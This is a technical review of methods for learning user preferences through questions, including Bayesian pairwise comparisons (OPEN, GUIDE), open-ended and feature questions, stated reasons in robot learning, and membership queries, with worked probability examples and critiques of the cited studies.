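Suppose there are only two kinds of user, equally common. Science fans put a weight of 2 on science and 0 on sport, and sports fans do the reverse. The system offers an article on science and an article on sport. A science fan picks science with probability 0.88 and a sports fan does so with probability 0.12. If the user picks science, Bayes' rule gives

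P(science fan) = (0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88

The remaining uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.53 bits, a gain of about 0.47 bits. Picking sport would have reduced it by the same amount, so the expected gain is also 0.47 bits. A balanced yes/no question that people answer wrongly 12% of the time has the same expected gain.

The gain depends heavily on how strong the preferences are. With weights of 1 instead of 2, it would be only 0.16 bits. Repeating the question also yields less information than asking it the first time. If the user has chosen science once, the next answer has about a one-in-five chance of contradicting that choice and returning the system to even odds, so the expected gain from a repeat is 0.21 bits. A system that maximises expected gain will usually move on to other topics.

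Real users can have infinitely many combinations of weights, so they can't be divided into just two kinds, and the exact update requires an integral with no simple solution. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* addresses the same problem with a particle filter, as OPEN does. The filter replaces the full range of possible users with a sample of specific ones. Handa and colleagues call these personas, and each is a complete set of ten weights.

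Take four personas for whom the science article beats the sports article by 2, 1, 0 and −2. If the user picks science, the probabilities that these personas would have done the same are 0.88, 0.73, 0.50 and 0.12. Dividing each by their total gives shares of 39%, 33%, 22% and 5%. The average difference between the two articles, weighted by these shares, rises from 0.25 to 1.01. OPEN then fits a bell curve to the reweighted personas and draws a fresh set from it. Without the fresh draw, a few personas would soon hold nearly all the weight and the others would contribute nothing. (The formula that Handa and colleagues print for the centre of the curve averages the shares themselves, which would give the same value after every answer. Anyone rebuilding OPEN should presumably average the weighted personas.)

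The fresh draw loses some information if, as the formulas suggest, OPEN fits a separate curve to each topic. Suppose a user picks science and travel over sport and cooking. If the user later turns out to have little interest in science, travel was probably the reason for the choice. Separate curves do not preserve this connection between the two topics.

OPEN's starting beliefs also treat the ten weights as unrelated, although people who like one topic often like another. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) learns such correlations from the complete profiles of earlier users, so an answer about one criterion changes the predictions for criteria the system never asks about. After five questions to simulated users, the assistant's responses reached 80.8% alignment with their preferences, against 68.5% for a questioner trained by reinforcement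 learning. The learned correlations contributed most of the gain, while adapting the questions to earlier answers saved about one question per conversation. If the same holds for OPEN, it might improve more with better starting beliefs than with better questions.

Every option in OPEN's comparisons has exactly two topics, so adding 1 to all ten weights raises each option's appeal by 2 and changes no choice. OPEN therefore cannot determine from these comparisons whether a user likes most topics or dislikes most of them. This could matter for real articles, because GPT-4 may rate one as covering a single topic and another as covering three.

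A weighted sum is also a simplification, though researchers still use it. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, multiply d by a parameter β that sets how noisy the choices are. Their simulated students choose between tutoring answers in different styles. The reported scores imply that even a linear rule fitted to each student in hindsight would remove only about four-fifths of the avoidable loss from showing random pairs. Some of the remaining fifth comes from the simulated students' inconsistent judgements.

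### Six conditions and fifteen pairs of articles

Handa and colleagues collected 30 articles from the *New York Times*, on subjects ranging from what to cook this week to the fighting in Myanmar, and paired them at random. Participants recruited through Prolific answered questions for five minutes and then chose one article from each of the 15 pairs. Everyone saw the same pairs, with the headline and opening lines of each article.

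The six conditions combined four ways of asking with two predictors.

| Questions | Predictor | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons chosen by OPEN, worded by GPT-4 | Bayesian model | 44 |
| Comparisons chosen and worded by GPT-4 | Bayesian model | 48 |
| Comparisons chosen by OPEN, shown as raw features | Bayesian model | 39 |
| Comparisons chosen by OPEN, worded by GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 44 |
| Comparisons chosen and worded by GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 41 |
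| Open questions written by GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 39 |

For the Bayesian predictor, GPT-4 scores the test articles on the ten topics, and the Bayesian model then picks the article with the higher expected chance of being chosen. When GPT-4 is the predictor, it reads the conversation and predicts which article the user will prefer. Handa and colleagues list 44 people in each of the two conditions with OPEN's worded questions, and they describe the two predictors as working from the same sequence of questions. They may therefore have analysed the same conversations twice, although they also write that they recruited new participants for each test.

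Handa and colleagues score each condition by time-integrated delta accuracy (TIDA). Like the main score of Li and colleagues, TIDA is the area under a curve of improvement over time, but it uses the share of the 15 choices predicted correctly instead of p(correct). A predictor therefore doesn't score higher by being more confident in the same choices.

Fifteen choices per person give only a rough measure of accuracy. With 44 people in each of two groups, chance alone would produce a gap of about 5 percentage points or more in final accuracy one time in twenty. Handa and colleagues chart TIDA with standard errors but report no significance tests for the differences between conditions.

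### Results with two predictors

When GPT-4 made the predictions, open questions far outperformed comparisons, whether OPEN or GPT-4 had chosen the comparisons. Open questions also did well in Li and colleagues' articles task. But the best of the six combinations was OPEN's comparisons with the Bayesian predictor. Open questions could not be used with this predictor, because it accepts only a choice between two options, not a written answer.

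An answer is therefore more useful to one predictor than to another. A language model can predict a lot from text like "Mostly baking and travel, and please no politics." A record of ten clicks is harder for it to use, because it has to work out weights that fit all ten choices at once. The Bayesian model does this calculation after every click. Expected information gain assumes a predictor that makes full use of each answer, and GPT-4 apparently fell well short of that.

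Other models have had the same difficulty. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), the 2024 models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro predicted a person's choices hardly any better with ten of their earlier choices in the prompt than with none. *BED-LLM* (2025) uses a language model itself as the probability model and chooses questions by information gain. In tests with 200 simulated film viewers, its recommendations were rated higher than those from a model simply prompted to ask questions. The advantage was clearest when the questioner and the simulated viewer came from different model families, which is closer to questioning a human user.

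OPEN's choice of questions also helped. When both used the Bayesian predictor, OPEN's comparisons did better than GPT-4's. One participant complained that GPT-4 didn't compare their earlier choices with each other to pinpoint their interests. OPEN tends to do this, because comparing two topics that both seem to appeal to the user can show which has the larger weight.

TIDA makes the two predictors harder to compare because it measures improvement from the starting point, and they probably start at different points. The Bayesian model begins with weights centred on zero, so its first guesses should be close to coin flips, while GPT-4 can already predict some of what people like to read. If GPT-4 went from 60% to 68% and the Bayesian model from 50% to 66%, the Bayesian model would have twice the gain and still be less accurate. Comparisons between question formats under the same predictor are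 less affected, so the advantage of open questions with GPT-4 is better supported than OPEN's overall win.

The test may also have favoured comparisons. Participants who had spent five minutes choosing between pairs of articles then chose between more pairs, which is the kind of choice the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Suppose a user prefers politics to sport but would not read about either. Handa and colleagues would count a prediction of "politics" as correct. Li and colleagues had participants judge each article on its own, so the right answer to both would be no, and OPEN would need an extra question to find the user's threshold for reading an article. A user who answers an open question by saying they rarely read the news has already given this information.

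The format of the test can't explain everything, though. When GPT-4 made the predictions, open questions beat comparisons on the same 15 pairs. Comparisons matched the format of the test, but that didn't make up for how little use GPT-4 could make of the clicks.

The open questions might also have done better with a more capable questioner. One participant said the chatbot "continued to ask the same exact question in the same way", and another said it seemed to have its own agenda. Handa and colleagues ran GPT-4 at a temperature of 0, which makes it choose the most likely wording each time and may have encouraged repetition. OPEN's comparisons were less likely to become repetitive, because the expected gain of a question falls once the user has answered it.

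### Rankings, raw features and effort

Handa and colleagues also asked participants to rank the ten topics by importance. They turned each ranking into weights, using either equal or exponentially growing steps, and used these to predict the same person's choices. The predictions were poor, and considerably worse than those from the weights that OPEN had learned. Reducing OPEN's weights to a plain ranking also made its predictions less accurate.

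An order alone is not enough to tell which combination of topics a user prefers. Suppose a user ranks science first, cooking second, travel third and sport last. If the weights are 3, 1, 0.9 and 0, science and sport (3 in total) beat cooking and travel (1.9). If the weights are 3, 2.5, 2 and 0, the ranking is the same but cooking and travel win by 4.5 to 3. A ranking by importance also leaves unclear where to put a topic the user strongly dislikes. It could go near the top, because it matters a great deal, or at the bottom.

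Handa and colleagues take this result to suggest that prompts and other descriptions that people write themselves may be less useful than methods that track precise weights. That goes further than the evidence, because a person writing a prompt can say that they love science and only tolerate cooking, which they can't do by ranking ten fixed topics. The result shows that asking people to rank features is a poor substitute for observing their choices, at least with the conversions that Handa and colleagues tried.

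In the condition with raw features, participants saw each option as a row of values and had to use a list of topic descriptions to work out what it meant. OPEN had selected the questions it calculated to be most informative, yet the results were much worse than with GPT-4's wording. One participant wrote that they were "thoroughly confused" before they figured out what to do. The calculation assumes that people choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, an assumption that fails when they misread the options. The worded version also came with two example articles, which may account for some of the improvement.

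Participants reported similar mental effort in all conditions, so they found clicking on one of two options no easier than writing an answer to an open question, perhaps because each option combined two topics and some choices were between unrelated attractions. Handa and colleagues also asked participants how well the questions had covered their preferences. Participants rated GPT-4's own comparisons highly before the test but significantly lower afterwards, and these comparisons did not lead to better predictions. Users' confidence at the end of the questions is therefore a poor guide to how much the system has learned.

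### Open answers in an explicit preference model

The experiment has no condition in which the Bayesian model makes predictions from open answers. Handa and colleagues suggest this for future work, and researchers have since built systems that could do it. The main obstacle is that the model needs the probability that each possible user would give a particular answer. The Bradley–Terry formula gives this probability when users choose between two options, but no comparable formula exists for answers written as sentences.

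*QuickLAP* (2025), a method for semi-autonomous agents, gets around this by turning a remark into numbers. One language-model step identifies the features the remark is about, and another estimates which way their weights should shift and how certain that estimate is. The system treats the estimated shift as a noisy measurement of the user's true weights and combines it with physical corrections in the same Bayesian update.

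*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) extends OPEN's particle filter in a similar way. When a user writes something, a language model scores it against every dimension in the preference model. In the news example, "I read anything about baking and can't stand politics" would score positively on cooking, negatively on politics and close to zero elsewhere. Personas whose preferences match the remark gain weight, and the others lose it. *GUIDE* limits the size of this update so that no single sentence decides the outcome. The limit is a design decision, and a badly chosen one would give remarks too much or too little influence.

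They tested GUIDE on investment advice with five simulated investors and 75 portfolios. Every method recommended a portfolio after each of 15 turns. They measured each recommendation's regret, which is how much worse it was for that investor than the best portfolio available. The task here is to make one good choice out of many, so this test does not have the bias towards comparisons that the news test may have had. The average regret was as follows.

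| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Turn 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN | 0.678 | 0.560 | 0.455 |
| GUIDE, comparisons only, no population data, no search for new dimensions | 0.442 | 0.233 | 0.077 |
| GUIDE, comparisons only | 0.279 | 0.042 | 0.027 |
| GUIDE, all question types | 0.278 | 0.038 | 0.081 |

The question format does not explain OPEN's poor result, because the simplest version of GUIDE also asked only comparisons and finished with a sixth of OPEN's regret. The two differed more in their features. GPT-5.4 mini invented ten broad yes-or-no features for OPEN, whereas GUIDE used measured properties such as risk and fees. GUIDE had a further advantage because the simulated investors' hidden preferences were themselves weighted sums of portfolio features.

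In GUIDE, the additional question types helped slightly up to turn 5 and hurt after that. Tiwari and colleagues think that late questions of a less recently used type disturbed estimates that were already good. The table doesn't isolate the value of open answers, because "all question types" also adds questions about rules and about the importance of dimensions, and the search for new dimensions already uses what the investor writes. Tiwari and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Opus 4.7 do the whole task without a preference model. GUIDE reached its lowest regret faster than these models for two of the five investors and was only competitive for the other three. GPT-4's weakness as a predictor in 2024 may therefore not carry over to current models.

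A language model can also convert an open answer into comparisons. *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applies this to problems such as designing a car body, where each design produces several measurable outcomes and a decision maker has to weigh them. The decision maker answers questions in words, and a language model then predicts which of two outcomes this person would prefer, for up to 64 pairs per round. A statistical model learns from these labels as if the person had supplied them. Asking the language model to score each outcome directly worked less well.

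A user can settle many comparisons with one sentence. Saying that safety matters more than weight, and that weight doesn't matter below a certain limit, decides most comparisons between designs that differ in those two respects. Over ten test problems, one message per round did at least as well as 8 to 16 direct comparisons per round. Its advantage was largest in the first rounds, and the methods with direct comparisons later caught up.

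The figure of 8 to 16 comes from conditions that favoured open questions. The decision maker was a language model, Llama 3.3, with a written description of the preferences it was meant to express. Few people could describe their own priorities so completely. The direct comparisons, however, were free of errors, which favoured that format. The 64 labels are also less independent than they look. If the language model misinterprets one sentence, dozens of labels may be wrong in the same way, and a statistical model that treats errors as independent will overstate the certainty of the result.

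*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) provides some evidence from people on adding words to a Bradley–Terry model. It reports two preregistered experiments, one with 450 participants judging moral dilemmas and one with 449 choosing films. Each person made 20 choices between two options. In some conditions, the system followed each choice with up to three plain-language guesses about what had motivated it, such as that the person likes emotional depth. Participants confirmed each guess, removed it, or changed its strength on a five-step scale from "skip" to "love". These structured corrections are not open answers, but they bring a person's own account of their preferences into the same model as their choices.

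Confirming or removing guesses made predictions 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the choices alone for the dilemmas, but had no clear effect for films (−0.7 points, well within chance). Adjusting the strength added 2.3 points for the dilemmas and 2.6 for films. The corrections helped most after only a few choices, as the open answers did in LILO, and their advantage disappeared as participants made more choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues compared predictions from the same choices with and without the corrections, so they did not test whether spending the extra time on more choices would have improved predictions as much.

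In every condition, participants preferred the summaries of their tastes that included their corrections, even for films with the confirm-or-remove method, where accuracy did not improve. The two results are not perfectly comparable, because participants saw summaries made with the settings used during the session, while the accuracy figures come from settings tuned afterwards. Still, a system that lets people correct its description of them may please them without predicting their choices any better.

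## Asking which features matter

OPEN needs a series of clicks to work out how much a user cares about travel or politics, while a feature question asks the user directly. If people know what matters to them and can say so, one answer could replace many comparisons. Most of the evidence comes from robotics, where researchers often describe behaviour using named features, such as speed or distance, that users can also talk about.

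### Three questions for a robot to ask

Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, compared three kinds of question that a robot can ask after a person has shown it a skill. In a label query, the robot performs a movement (a generated example, in this report's terms) and asks whether it was right. The robot can also move to a new starting position and ask the person to demonstrate the skill from there. Or it can ask a feature question, such as whether the angle of a bottle matters.

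Rejecting a robot's movement, like rejecting an email address, doesn't show which part was wrong. A demonstration avoids this problem, but it takes longer, and the person decides most of what it contains. An answer about a feature applies to many movements if the robot and the person mean the same thing by it.

Cakmak and Thomaz had 12 participants play the learner to see which of these questions people would ask. For each of four tasks, such as stacking coloured circles into a "sandwich", the participants watched two recorded demonstrations, then questioned the experimenter and performed the task. On average they asked 41 questions in a session of about 25 minutes. Of these, 82% were about features, 14% were requests to judge an action and 4% were requests for a demonstration.

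Cakmak and Thomaz counted any general question about an aspect of the task as a feature question, and divided these questions into four kinds.

| What the learner asks | Share of the questions about features |
|---|---|
| Does it have to be this way? | 35% |
| Does it matter? | 28% |
| Can it be this way? | 27% |
| What can it be? | 10% |

Only "Does it matter?" is a feature question in the narrower sense used here, and it made up 28% of the 82%, or about 23% of all questions. "Does it have to be green?" and "Can it be green?" are yes/no questions about a rule. Participants clearly preferred general questions to judgements of single attempts, but most of their questions were not about what matters. They also had little reason to request a demonstration, because they could replay both recordings at any time.

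Participants used an action or gesture with 59% of their questions about features, such as holding a block in several ways while asking whether the grip mattered. Showing the feature makes a question easier to answer because nobody has to name it.

In a second experiment, 18 people taught three skills to Simon, a humanoid robot. They demonstrated each skill twice and then answered two scripted questions about it. At the end they ranked the three question types.

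| | Label | Demonstration | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who found it smartest | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| Participants who found it most informative | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Participants who found it easiest to answer | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Seconds the robot took to ask | 14.1 | 7.4 | 9.6 |
| Seconds the person took to answer | 3.3 | 24.1 | 7.2 |

Only the ranking for smartness was statistically significant, and it measures an impression. Cakmak and Thomaz used no learning algorithm, so they could not check whether Simon would have learned more from the questions that seemed smart. They also tied each question type to one skill. The label questions were always about pouring cereal, and in one of them Simon tipped the box too early. That obvious mistake may have made the robot look less smart, regardless of the question format. Both feature questions were yes/no questions about rules, one on whether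 to keep the bottle's orientation at the start and the other on whether Simon could pour from different heights.

The average answering time for feature questions includes a few people who did not understand the question until the experimenter repeated it. Without them, the average falls to 4.1 seconds, close to the time for labels.

Quick answers sometimes left out a condition. One participant said the question about heights had no yes/no answer because "it depended". Another answered yes to a question about the cereal but noted in the questionnaire that this held only for a full box. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) deals with such cases by letting users say whether a feature depends on the context. If it does, the system shows two situations and asks in which one the robot respects that feature better. The user can also answer that they are equivalent.

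### Learning with and without feature questions

In *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries*, Bobu, Paxton and colleagues (2021) measured how much a robot learns from the same three types of question. They trained a neural network on nine spatial concepts, such as whether one object is near another, above it or in front of it. The network learned either from labels on random arrangements of objects or from demonstrations, in which the teacher chose the arrangement.

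In half of the conditions, the robot first asked three feature questions: whether the concept concerns a single object, whether it depends on the objects' absolute or relative positions, and whether their size matters. Bobu and colleagues used the answers to remove inputs to the network. If size didn't matter, for example, the network no longer received the objects' dimensions.

Feature questions considerably sped up learning for all nine concepts, both when combined with labels and when combined with demonstrations. Demonstrations did better than labels for random arrangements on seven concepts. For these seven, only about 7 in 100 random arrangements were positive examples on average, so a robot could usually guess the label in advance. At that rate, even a perfect label gives only 0.38 bits of information. The demonstrations, by contrast, contained equal numbers of positive and negative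 examples.

Three questions with two possible answers each provide at most 3 bits, which seems too little to explain such a broad improvement. The answers probably help so much because nothing built into a neural network accounts for the chance that size is irrelevant, so it needs many labels to learn to ignore it. An ideal learner whose prior included this possibility would gain less from the answers. Expected information gain can therefore undervalue feature questions for the learners people use in practice.

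Demonstrations also take more time. An expert needed 2 minutes to label 100 arrangements and 10 minutes to demonstrate 100. With feature questions, learning from demonstrations levelled off after 200 to 300 demonstrations, which take 20 to 30 minutes at that rate. When the robot chose which arrangements the expert would label instead of drawing them at random, accuracy could reach 80% after 500 labels, which take 10 minutes.

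Bobu and colleagues used a simulated teacher in these comparisons, and it always answered the feature questions correctly. They tested wrong labels too, and the method still worked at error rates of about 1 to 10%. A wrong answer to a feature question could do more harm, because if a user says that size doesn't matter when it does, the network never receives the sizes and later labels can't correct the mistake. The researchers also wrote the three questions knowing which concepts the robot would learn.

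### Asking for the reason behind a choice

In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018), a user watches two simulated drives by an autonomous car and picks the better one. The user then says which of seven features, including speed, distance to other cars and position in the lane, was most responsible for that choice. Picking a feature can provide up to 2.8 bits of information, compared with at most 1 bit from choosing between the drives.

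The model for the choice is the Bradley–Terry model with a parameter for how consistently people choose. The model for the reason has a similar form:

P(user names feature f) = e^(β · |θ_f · d_f|) / Σᵢ e^(β · |θᵢ · dᵢ|)

Here θ_f is the user's weight for feature f, d_f is the difference between the two drives on that feature, and β sets how reliably the user names the right one. (The formula as Basu and colleagues print it takes the absolute value of the difference only, which would make people unlikely to name a feature they dislike. Their formula for estimating β uses the absolute value of the whole product, as here.)

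The probability of the full answer is the probability of the choice multiplied by the probability of the reason. Suppose the first drive is one unit faster than the second and leaves a gap to other cars that is one unit wider. Four kinds of user are equally common, and each has a weight of 2 or −2 on one of these features and 0 on the other. Both consistency parameters are 1. A user picks the first drive and gives its speed as the reason.

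| Kind of user | Before the answer | After the choice | After the choice and the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes high speed | 25% | 44% | 78% |
| Likes low speed | 25% | 6% | 10% |
| Likes wide gaps | 25% | 44% | 10% |
| Likes narrow gaps | 25% | 6% | 1% |

People who like speed and people who like wide gaps both prefer the first drive, so only the reason they give distinguishes them. In this example, the choice and the reason each have an expected gain of 0.47 bits.

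The reason also raises the probability that the user likes low speed from 6% to 10%, although this user has just picked the faster drive. Basu and colleagues treat the choice and the reason as independent once the weights are known, so the reason is evidence that speed matters to the user, but not of whether the user prefers it high or low. The system can therefore learn from a correct reason even if the user clicked on the wrong drive. Basu and colleagues also mention an alternative that would accept a feature as a reason only if it favours the chosen drive.

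The formula multiplies each feature's weight by the difference between the two options, so the feature a user names may not be the one that matters most to them in general. Suppose a user has a weight of 3 on the gap and 1 on speed. If two drives differ by 0.1 in the gap and by 1 in speed, the gap contributes 0.3 to the choice and speed contributes 1, so "speed" is the right answer. A system that treated this answer as a general ranking would get the user's priorities backwards.

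In simulations with 20 sets of true weights and up to 40 queries, adding the reason led to better estimates of the weights and to driving that suited the simulated user better. This held for perfect users and for users who made realistic errors. To find a realistic error rate, Basu and colleagues ran a small pilot, in which people's choices were much more consistent when they also gave reasons. The estimated consistency parameter was 5.65 with reasons and 1.6 without. For two drives that differ by 0.5 in appeal, this means a 94% chance of picking the better one when giving reasons, compared with 69% otherwise.

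Thinking about reasons may have helped people choose, but the pairs were different too. When the system is going to ask for a reason, it tends to select drives that differ in only a few features, and these are probably easier to compare. The realistic simulations therefore combine the benefits of extra information and easier pairs.

Basu and colleagues then tested the method with ten students, all with at least a year's driving experience. Each answered 20 queries with reasons and 20 without. The students then compared the driving that the system had learned from each set of answers in ten new traffic situations, and chose the version learned with reasons 74% of the time. They also rated it as closer to what they wanted. They gave an average rating of 6.3 out of 7 when asked whether giving reasons had improved their ability to compare drives.

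This is the most direct evidence here that people's stated reasons help a system learn, but it comes from only ten people. The comparison also gave both methods the same number of queries, although a query with a reason requires two answers. A fairer test for a designer would give both methods the same amount of the user's time.

Later methods use reasons differently. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) treats features the user does not mention as unimportant. If someone chooses between two mushrooms by spice level and colour, the system swaps their other features and assumes the preference stays the same. With five unmentioned features, each swapped or not, one comparison becomes 32. This saves many questions if the user named every relevant feature, but if they forgot one, half of the 32 examples swap it, and the system may learn the wrong preference from them. *Causally Robust Reward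 Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) also learns from the user's choices and rationales.

### Pairs that people can tell apart

Sometimes a user has no reason to give because the options seem equally good. In simulations by Basu and colleagues, letting such users answer "I don't know" improved learning. For one set of true weights, the probability that the system assigned to weights close to the truth after 40 queries rose from 0.6 to at least 0.8. But it fell to 0.23 when the system also took this answer into account in choosing its questions. Basu and colleagues suspect that volume removal, the method used to select questions, caused the drop. Bıyık and colleagues criticised this method a year later.

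Volume removal does not separate the system's uncertainty about an answer from the user's own, so it gives its highest score even to a pair of identical options. Also asking the user for a reason does not fix this. If two drives are identical, all 14 combinations of a choice and a feature are equally likely for every user, so the pair still gets the highest possible score.

Bıyık and colleagues tested whether expected information gain, which does take the user's uncertainty into account, produces questions that are easier for people to answer. Fifteen participants compared behaviours in two simulations, a driving task and a robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 compared movements of a real robot arm. Everyone answered 30 questions per task in random order, half selected by volume removal and half by information gain. Participants rated the information-gain questions as significantly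 easier in all three tasks. In the two simulations, they also said less often that they could not tell a pair apart when answering the information-gain questions, and they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from them.

These participants had to pick one of the two options, so the study does not show how people use an "About Equal" answer. Bıyık and colleagues' simulated users have a 46% chance of giving this answer when the options are equally good, 22% when one is better by 2, and 4% when it is better by 4.

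An "About Equal" answer can replace a feature question, because it can show that a feature is unimportant without the user having to think about features in general. Suppose two drives differ only in speed, by one unit, and the user's weight on speed is equally likely to be 0 or 4. If the user answers "About Equal", the probability that speed doesn't matter to them rises from 50% to 92%. If the drives also differ in their distance from other cars, the answer is ambiguous, because the user may care about both features and find that the differences cancel out.

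Bıyık and colleagues can steer the selection towards clearer pairs by adding a penalty that is lowest when the two options differ much more in one feature than in any other. They tested this penalty only in simulation.

Comparisons are harder to separate from feature questions in the user study because participants ranked the features before comparing anything. The researchers described the features in plain language and asked for the ranking to encourage consistent preferences. Some participants may then have applied their ranking to the comparisons, so their choices may have been more consistent than those of people who start without one.

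### Turning learned weights into sentences

A system can estimate a user's weights and let the user correct the estimate, instead of asking for the weights outright. Wojtowicz and colleagues did this with the moral dilemmas and films described earlier. To get features that people can discuss, they had a language model, Qwen3-32B, write reasons for choosing either option in 100 pairs. The model then condensed the reasons into ten dimensions, such as emotional depth and humour for films. It also judged which options scored higher on each dimension, so that the system could learn to score any option on all ten.

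In the groups that only made choices and never saw the ten dimensions, predictions based on those dimensions were 8.1 percentage points more accurate for dilemmas, and 6.8 for films, than predictions based on ten random directions in the same data. So part of the benefit of named features comes without asking the user about them.

Participants in the other groups corrected guesses that the system wrote. The system selected the three dimensions on which the two options differed most, relative to the usual range, and turned each difference into one of five phrases. For films, these ran from "prefer to skip" to "love". Someone who chose a quiet drama over an action film might read "You aren't into action intensity."

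Each phrase corresponds to a number, and the system averages these numbers for each dimension to get the stated weights, θ̄. It then looks for the weights θ that minimise

(misfit to the choices) + (λ/2) · ‖θ‖² + (μ/2) · ‖θ − θ̄‖²

The λ term keeps the weights small, and the μ term pulls them towards what the user has stated. The system ignores the corrections if μ is zero and gives them more influence than the choices if μ is large. Before combining the two, the system rescales the stated weights to the same overall size as those learned from choices, so that μ mainly reflects how much it relies on the user's statements.

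Accepting a sentence is weak evidence, because the system derived it from the choice the participant had just made. A hurried participant who accepts everything mostly repeats information the system already has. It is also unclear how people understood the sentences. Someone who usually loves action films but wanted something quiet that day could reasonably keep the sentence about action or remove it.

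### How well people know their own weights

The best value of μ in the film and dilemma experiments indicates how far to trust what people say about themselves. During the sessions, Wojtowicz and colleagues set it to 2 for dilemmas and 1 for films. When they later searched for the settings that predicted best, the value for dilemmas was nearly always between 0.01 and 1. The gains reported earlier come from this later search. With the original settings, three of the four groups that gave corrections had smaller gains, and only one gain was statistically significant.

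Wojtowicz and colleagues also ran simulations with the original settings. The simulated participants cared about only two or three of the ten dimensions, knew exactly how much they cared about each, and answered incorrectly one time in ten. The corrections improved accuracy by the following percentage points.

| Task and type of correction | Simulated participants | Real participants |
|---|---|---|
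| Dilemmas, confirm or remove | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| Dilemmas, change the phrase | 5.7 | 1.1 |
| Films, confirm or remove | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Films, change the phrase | 1.2 | 0.5 |

Real participants' corrections helped less in all four cases. The difference was largest for changing the phrase in the dilemmas, where participants stated the strength of a preference themselves. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest that people may systematically overstate some dimensions and understate others. The difference could also have other explanations. There were only 50 simulated participants per group, their preferences fitted the model perfectly, and the number the system assigns to "love" may not match what real people mean by it.

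Participants would probably not have noticed the problem. They preferred the corrected summaries about twice as strongly for films as for dilemmas, even though the corrections hardly improved predictions for films at the original settings.

People can also be wrong about the direction of a preference. Basu and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that people think they want an autonomous car to drive as they do, but prefer a more defensive car. A feature question about driving style would have recorded this mistaken belief, while a comparison between two drives could have corrected it. In the OPEN study, rankings of topics predicted choices poorly, which is further evidence against asking for general weights.

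General questions about which features matter are difficult partly because a feature's importance depends on how much the options differ, which the question usually leaves out. The answer to "How much does speed matter?" depends on whether the cars differ by 2 kilometres per hour or 50. A user asked to explain a particular choice knows the difference because they can see both options. This may be why reasons helped in the driving study while rankings did badly in the news study, though the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

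The harm from a mistaken answer also depends on what the system does with it. In the example with four kinds of user, a wrong reason lowers the probability the system gives to the right feature from 50% to 12%. One correct reason for a similar pair brings it back to 50%, and further correct answers raise it. A system that deletes a feature because the user called it irrelevant cannot recover in this way. Keeping the feature with a small starting weight would be safer, because later choices could still show that it matters.

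## Asking users to judge generated inputs

People who can't say how much a feature matters can often still judge an example. The hard part is finding examples whose labels are informative, and a system has the most freedom if it can make them up. Li and colleagues let GPT-4 choose which articles, moral situations and email addresses to invent, but computer scientists had worked out much earlier how to choose invented inputs and how many questions a good choice can save.

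### Finding a threshold by halving

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) calls this kind of question a membership query. The learner can construct any input and ask whether it belongs to the set being learned. In Angluin's example, the set contains all pairs of poker hands in which the first hand beats the second. If the learner asks about a pair in which the first hand has two twos and the second has two jacks, the answer is no.

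Membership queries can greatly reduce the number of examples a user has to label. Suppose a user wants the heating on whenever the room is colder than some temperature between 0 and 32 degrees, and the system has to find this threshold. It first asks whether the user would want the heating on at 16 degrees. If so, the threshold is higher, and the system next asks about 24 degrees. If not, it asks about 8. Each answer halves the range, which is 1 degree wide after five answers and 1/32 of a degree wide after ten.

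If the user labels temperatures drawn uniformly at random from the range, the gap around the threshold averages 2/(n + 2) of the range after n labels. Narrowing it to 1 degree takes 62 labels, and to 1/32 of a degree, 2,046. In general, matching b well-chosen questions takes 2^(b+1) − 2 random labels, a number that grows exponentially with b. Most of the random labels add no information. For example, once the system knows that the user wants the heating on at 15 degrees, it can already infer the label for 5 degrees.

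A question can't always halve the remaining possibilities. Angluin considers a user who accepts exactly one string of n zeros and ones. If the system asks whether the user accepts a particular string (a membership query), each "no" rules out only that string. Finding the right one therefore takes 2^n − 1 queries in the worst case, or 1,023 for strings of ten digits. The system can find it with a single question if it instead proposes a string and asks whether the user accepts any other, and a user who says yes has to name one.

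### Blurs between a 5 and a 7

Baum proposed training neural networks with such questions in *Neural net algorithms that learn in polynomial time from examples and queries* (1991), and expected that a human expert could answer them for most problems of interest. Baum and Lang, in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, tested the method on networks that label an input by which side of several flat boundaries it falls on. The learner starts with one positive and one negative example, so at least one boundary must cross the straight line between them. It asks for the label of the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats. Each answer locates the crossing point with one more bit of precision. With one such point for each dimension of the input, the learner can determine the whole boundary.

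In these tests, a computer supplied the labels. For networks with 100 inputs and 50 boundaries, or 200 inputs and 30 boundaries, the method reached 99% accuracy in an hour and a half of computing time. Training on labelled examples in the usual way got stuck at about 90% after 150 hours.

Lang and Baum tried the method on handwritten digits, with people answering the questions. Their 1992 paper was titled "Query learning can work poorly when a human oracle is used" (an oracle is whoever answers the learner's questions). According to *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997), the algorithm typically asked about something like a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7. People answered very inconsistently, and the attempt failed.

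The method fails because the midpoint between two images is their pixel-by-pixel average, and the average of a 5 and a 7 is not a digit that anyone would write. Halving makes this worse because each answer brings the next image closer to the boundary, where questions should in theory be most informative but people are least able to answer them.

More natural inputs would solve only part of the problem. Angluin and colleagues cite findings from psychology that people are usually inconsistent about exactly where a concept ends. Room temperatures of 18.03 and 18.06 degrees are as hard to tell apart as the robot speeds of 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, so halving the range probably stops being useful after five or six questions. A wrong answer also makes the system discard the half that contains the threshold, so all its later questions are about the wrong half.

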